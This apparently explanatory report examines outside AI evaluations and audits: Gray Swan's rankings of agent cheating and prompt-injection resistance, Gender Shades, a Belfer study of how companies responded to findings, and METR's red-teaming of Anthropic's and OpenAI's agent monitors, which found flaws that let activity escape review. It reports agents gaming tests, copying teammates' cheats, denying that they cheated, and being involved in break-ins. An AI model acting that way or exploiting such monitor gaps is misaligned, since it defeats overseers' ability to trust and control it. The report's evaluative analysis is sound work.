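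The models' ranking also depends on the risk being tested. Google's Gemini 4 models did worse than the leaders on cheating but came first at resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. Attackers had a 2.3% chance of compromising Gemini 4 Argon within 15 different attacks, compared with 94.3% for Nemotron, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of TechCrunch's article on the tracker. Faisal instead wrote that attackers had succeeded against Nemotron "in 94.3% of 15 attempts", which reads as the success rate of single attacks. If each attack had the same independent chance of success, a 94.3% chance of at least one success in 15 would put that rate at about 17%.

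A buyer's instructions can matter as much as the choice of model. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports an experiment in which the security company Dreadnode gave 22 models the same 23 hacking challenges under three sets of instructions. The tendency to cheat fell from 33.0% to 8.5% when the instructions listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant failure, but four models cheated more when instructed not to. Models may also cheat more in hacking challenges than in office work. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five leading models cheated when the UK's AISI tested them on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked.

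Agents may also behave differently in teams. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents built on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate's cheat, and 94% copied a cheat that had been accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A buyer planning to run hundreds of agents together therefore can't assume that a model's low cheating score in tests of individual agents will hold for the group.

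Cheating is also hard to count. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, warns that both human inspectors and AI judges can be unreliable at spotting it, and proposes building known loopholes into the tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. OpenAI, in its guidance on outside evaluations, warns that refusals can hide the behaviour a test is meant to measure. A model that gave up on half of its tasks might have a low cheating rate because it had fewer chances to cheat, so a buyer should also look at how many tasks it finished honestly.

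### Gray Swan's other customers

Gray Swan earns money from the companies it ranks, though it says it keeps editorial control over the tracker. A sales page, *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, offers developers private red teaming with findings "rigorous enough to cite in your model card". The public contests supply attacks for this paid work. Gray Swan also sells training that makes downloadable models safer, so it could gain customers when such models do badly in its ranking. It is developing 12 more benchmarks with Nvidia, whose Nemotron model did badly on prompt injection.

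The closest tie is to OpenAI. Zico Kolter, a co-founder and the chief scientist of Gray Swan, also leads the OpenAI board's Safety and Security Committee, which has the final say on whether OpenAI releases a model, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026). OpenAI's models took the first four places for cheating. A good score for Astra also reflects well on a release that Kolter's committee could have stopped.

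None of this shows that Gray Swan favoured anyone. Its partner Nvidia came last on prompt injection, and Google, not OpenAI, came first. But readers need to know how much of Gray Swan's income comes from the developers it ranks. Transluce publishes such figures. Its *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that donations from Anthropic employees made up 32% of its revenue in 2025, and donations from OpenAI employees another 6%.

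Knowing about a conflict of interest does not tell a buyer whether the scores are right. Gray Swan publishes a change log and invites people to report errors, but outsiders cannot rerun its private tests. It could give the test items to an organisation that has no business with AI developers, and let that organisation choose a few models to retest.

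## Does publishing findings change what organisations do?

Repeating a test some time after publishing bad results shows whether the product has improved. The clearest study of this kind covers face-analysis software from 2017 and 2018. These products come from an earlier period of AI, but the study's design is still useful because it compared companies that an audit had named with companies that it had not.

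### Naming companies and testing them again

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classified people in photographs as male or female. Two existing sets of test photos showed mostly lighter-skinned people, so the researchers assembled a new one from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist made the final decision on each person's skin type, using a six-point scale that the researchers split into lighter and darker halves.

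In spring 2017 the three products were correct about 87.9% to 93.7% of the time overall, but all three did worst on darker-skinned women, who made up 21% of the photos and at least 61% of the errors. The pattern was the same in the South African photos alone, so differences in photo quality between countries probably do not explain it. A company could have used its overall accuracy to argue that its product was ready to sell.

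In December 2017 the researchers sent the three companies a version of the paper with the company names removed. The names became public in February 2018, when the New York Times covered the study. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) reports a repeat of the test in August 2018, which added two companies, Amazon and Kairos. The table gives error rates.

| Company | Named in the first audit? | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 | Lighter-skinned men, 2018 |
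|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 0.5% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 0.3% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | 0.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | 0.0% |

The photo set included about 270 darker-skinned women. Microsoft's product misclassified roughly 56 of them in 2017 and four in 2018, a change far too large to be due to chance.

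All three named companies improved most on the group where the audit had found the worst results. IBM and Microsoft also referred to *Gender Shades* when they announced their new versions. This is good evidence that the audit was one of their reasons for fixing the problem.

It is harder to tell how much difference the naming made. Face analysis might have been improving everywhere. The poor results for Amazon and Kairos count against this, but nobody had tested those two in 2017, so they may have improved too, from an even worse starting point. The researchers also did not choose companies at random. They picked Kairos partly because it had publicly discussed the first study, and Amazon because police were using its software.

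An audit's result can depend heavily on its method. In its own version of the test, IBM reported that its new software had an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, about a fifth of the 17% that Raji and Buolamwini found. IBM had counted only answers that the software gave with at least 99% confidence. Both figures could be correct, but a customer who used every answer would have seen an error rate closer to 17%.

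The companies may also have improved on this test more than on faces in general. The researchers had not shared the photo set before the retest, but their paper contained enough information to rebuild it. In 2019, NIST tested 189 algorithms on a different task, checking whether two photos show the same person. False matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, depending on the algorithm. The named companies' progress on classifying gender had evidently not eliminated racial disparities across the industry.

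In June 2020 IBM left the face-recognition market, Amazon said it would pause police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to police until there was a federal law on the technology. Campaigners had cited *Gender Shades* in letters to companies, and Kamala Harris, then a senator, had cited it in letters to federal agencies. But the announcements came during nationwide protests over racial justice, which were probably the more immediate cause.

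The audit also had a harmful side effect. To make its software work better on more kinds of face, IBM built a training set from Flickr photos without the consent of the people in them. *Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) sets out five ethical concerns about auditing face-analysis products and warns that auditors can add to the harms they are trying to expose.

### What AI companies did about outside findings

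An error rate on a fixed set of photos is easy to measure again, but findings about frontier models are harder to recheck because they are much more varied and the models change every few months. For *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, Stephen Casper and three colleagues at Harvard's Belfer Center therefore looked for public evidence that companies had responded. They collected evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026.

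| What the researchers counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Evaluation reports | 449 |
| Distinct findings about frontier models | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might be a credible hazard under developers' own safety frameworks | 211 |
| Findings that met the study's criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Of those 179, findings with a specific and proportionate response that the company had documented | 25 |

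The other 154 findings, or 86%, had no such response. A response counted only if it was a specific measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and the company publicly described it and explicitly attributed it to the finding.

Companies may have acted on some of the 86% of findings for which the researchers counted no response, because a fix counted only if the company described it and credited the evaluator. For example, in a test of GPT-6.2 Astra that came too late for the study, SecureBio reported that OpenAI had supplied a safer version after hearing about a weakness. The researchers would have counted that fix only if OpenAI had also described it and credited SecureBio.

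If companies had silently fixed half of the 154 findings with no documented response, they would have acted on 102 of the 179, or 57%, but the published share with no documented response would still be 86%. The true share of findings fixed could be almost anything above 14%, and even that minimum assumes that all 25 documented responses worked.

Some findings may not have needed a response, because the evaluator was mistaken or the company had already withdrawn the model. Companies had also had little time to respond to the newest reports. The researchers had to judge which responses were proportionate, and Casper had already argued for stronger outside scrutiny as a co-author of the paper by Charnock and colleagues that calls for embedded assessments. His earlier position is a reason for other researchers to repeat the classification, though it doesn't make the counts wrong.

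The 86% figure is still evidence about accountability, which in Bovens's sense requires an actor to explain and justify its conduct to a forum. A company that fixes a flaw without telling anyone may make its users safer, but outsiders cannot judge whether the fix was adequate. A buyer who reads about a serious weakness in a model will usually find no public statement from the developer about how it responded.

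The researchers found that policymakers had taken up just 40 of the 211 adverse findings (19%), with binding action in only one case. The researchers also compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommended formal procedures for companies to respond to findings and for verifying the fixes.

### Would private reporting have been enough?

Companies sometimes fix a flaw before the public hears of it. During its three-week exercise at Anthropic in March, METR found a fault in how the company's monitoring system identified internal agents' activity. The system could misclassify some of that activity, making it much less likely that anyone would check it. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR described the fault as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

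METR (2026) reported that Anthropic had already patched some of the vulnerabilities from that exercise, and that none of them severely undermined the major claims in Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6. Those patches came before METR's post, so the post cannot have caused them, although Anthropic may have acted because it expected METR to write about the exercise. Anthropic may also simply have wanted its monitoring to work, which is a good reason to fix a specific fault once someone points it out, particularly if the fix is easy.

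METR's post made public that Anthropic had patched only "some" of the vulnerabilities by then, which a private report could not have done. A customer or regulator could ask about the rest.

Publication added something similar at OpenAI. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes the exercise that the two carried out there from 21 July to 11 August. They read the company's code and the monitor's instructions, interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers, and gave OpenAI a 61-page internal report. METR published its much shorter account on 22 October, ten weeks after the exercise ended.

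By then, OpenAI had told METR that it had patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026) points out that METR had not checked this. The exercise also covered the system only as it stood on or before 21 July, while OpenAI was expanding it. The private report may well have been enough to get the flaws patched, but without the public post, outsiders would not know about OpenAI's claim, which still needs checking.

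Private reporting probably works less well when the fix is expensive. An engineer can repair a faulty monitor in an afternoon without the chief executive's approval. But if the finding means delaying a launch by three months, the company has a strong reason to dispute it, and an evaluator who cannot publish has little leverage.

*Gender Shades* cannot separate the effect of private notice from that of publicity either, because the companies received private notice and then bad publicity. IBM released its new version 66 days after the private notice, about two weeks after the New York Times article. It had probably started work before the article appeared, but it also knew the researchers intended to publish. Microsoft and Face++ took just over six months.

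Evaluators could run an experiment to test whether publishing flaws leads companies to fix more of them. They could report 100 flaws privately, publish a random half after 90 days and the other half after 180, and compare how many of each half the companies had fixed by day 180. If companies had fixed 40 of the 50 published early and 25 of the other 50, publication would probably have made a difference. The evaluators would have to leave out flaws that users urgently needed to know about, so the result might not apply to the most dangerous flaws.

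### Investigations and lawsuits

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents on 14 October 2026. Curi (2026) broke the story for Axios in *Scoop*. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of Axios's reporting, *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026), each demand ran to more than 50 pages and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. Most of those details came from one unnamed person familiar with the inquiry.

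When the FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, it had already confirmed that it was investigating them and other AI companies over possible risks to consumers. A subpoena helps the agency gather evidence before a possible lawsuit and does not mean that it has found wrongdoing. OpenAI responded, "We will engage constructively with the FTC" (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*).

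Axios linked the inquiry to that year's run of safety incidents. None of these accounts cites a benchmark, a system card or an outside audit as the reason for the inquiry. Published reports of the incidents probably contributed, because much of what the public knew about them came from Hugging Face's technical report and Anthropic's disclosure of its models' break-ins.

The request for marketing materials suggests that published documents could also serve as evidence. Investigators can compare what a company told its customers about safety with its internal records. A system card could be useful in that comparison even if it had nothing to do with the decision to investigate.

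California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). This case, too, is about an incident, which the state did not need an audit to learn of. The reported allegation does not show that a published test prompted the suit.

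In a case like this, a plaintiff could still use an earlier evaluation to show that the harm was foreseeable. An evaluator's warning to the company could be strong evidence whether or not it had been made public.

Published material has clearly helped officials in two other cases. The state attorneys general who wrote to OpenAI in August relied on Hugging Face's report and on journalism, and Florida's complaint used OpenAI's public statements. These sources were accounts of an incident or a company's descriptions of itself. There is much less public evidence that an unfavourable audit alone has led an American authority to act against a frontier developer.

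Incidents can also change a company's conduct without a court getting involved. Charnock and colleagues quote OpenAI as acknowledging that it "temporarily slowed model development" after the attack and "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". A warning in an audit report causes a company much less expense and delay, which helps explain why companies respond more visibly to incidents.

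### Publishing only the good audits

If organisations can choose which audits to publish, the public will see too many favourable ones. There is some evidence of this in New York, where auditors told researchers that several employers had paid for bias audits and then declined to publish them.

The public can see that frontier developers have the power to veto reviews, but not how often they use it. Anthropic had the right to veto METR's October review of its risk report. Jurkovic and colleagues say they changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's review and made only minor edits in response to its comments. They also expect different terms in future. Their account is reassuring about this one critical review, but if a developer vetoed a review, the public would see no such account.

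Charnock and colleagues mention exit clauses, which could let a developer withdraw from an assessment before its findings are published. An evaluator can announce the assessment at the start, so that readers know a report is missing if the developer withdraws.

### Testing less to have less to disclose

A company that looks for fewer problems will usually have fewer to report. Suppose one developer tests its model for 20 dangers and finds three, while another tests for four and finds none. A careless reader would conclude that the second model is safer, which might lead the first developer to test less next time.

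Legal risk could also make developers more cautious about what they let evaluators see. Charnock and colleagues cite Capital One, a bank that a federal court ordered to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. An AI developer might worry that an evaluator's notes could end up in court in the same way. The FTC also planned to send demands to third-party AI organisations, according to Axios's source. If these include evaluators, developers may become more cautious.

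Charnock and colleagues warn that while assessments remain voluntary, developers that agree to them take on legal and reputational risks that others avoid. This could discourage companies from taking part or lead them to allow less access. The prediction is reasonable, but the paper does not identify a developer that reduced its testing for this reason. Outsiders would struggle to detect such a decision, since a company can always say it cut a test because the test was not useful.

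The Belfer figures suggest that companies' incentive to avoid testing has been fairly weak so far. If most serious findings lead to no documented response and only one leads to binding action, a company loses little by letting evaluators publish. The incentive will grow if regulators start to punish companies for what evaluators find.

Compulsory audits help because a company cannot gain an advantage by refusing one, but they do not ensure that the auditor searches thoroughly. Regulators could also penalise a company less for a flaw it found itself, disclosed promptly and fixed than for one it failed to look for.

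### Lawyers and thinner reports

Companies remove important evidence from reports, as Anthropic did with METR's November assessment. Anthropic's stated reason was that the evidence could help other developers move faster, so this case does not show that fear of lawsuits made the report less informative. Lawyers may still make other reports less informative, because state laws against misleading safety claims give them a reason to replace "the monitor caught 92 of 100 attacks" with "the monitor performed well".

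This is a better argument for prescribing some of a report's contents than for abandoning publication, since readers usually learn more from a thin report than from none. If the law required every developer to state how many attacks were tried and how many succeeded, a lawyer could not remove those figures without putting the developer in breach of that law.

### Treating an audit as a seal of approval

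Readers who see that an outside body has audited a model may assume it passed. In *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini warn about claims that an AI product has been audited, because audits are still poorly defined and auditors have no widely used standards.

A forum essay, *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, argues that evaluation organisations do harm by moving the burden of proof away from AI companies. Experts warn that AI could cause human extinction but disagree about how likely this is and how to make AI safe, so the essay concludes that society should be cautious. On this view, a company should have to show that its model is safe before building it, but evaluation regimes in practice leave outsiders to show that it is dangerous.

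The objection is strongest when evaluators find nothing and everyone treats this as permission to proceed. It is weaker against evaluators that say plainly what a company has failed to prove, as METR did in October when it agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low but criticised the company's evidence. That puts the burden of proof back on Anthropic. Closing METR would not make Anthropic's obligations stricter, because only governments can require companies to prove safety before they build a model.

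Legislators might also see voluntary scrutiny as a reason not to regulate, but Illinois passed its audit law after several developers had already worked with outside evaluators.

Evaluators can make their work harder to misuse by requiring in the agreement that a company quoting the favourable findings also quote the report's stated limits.
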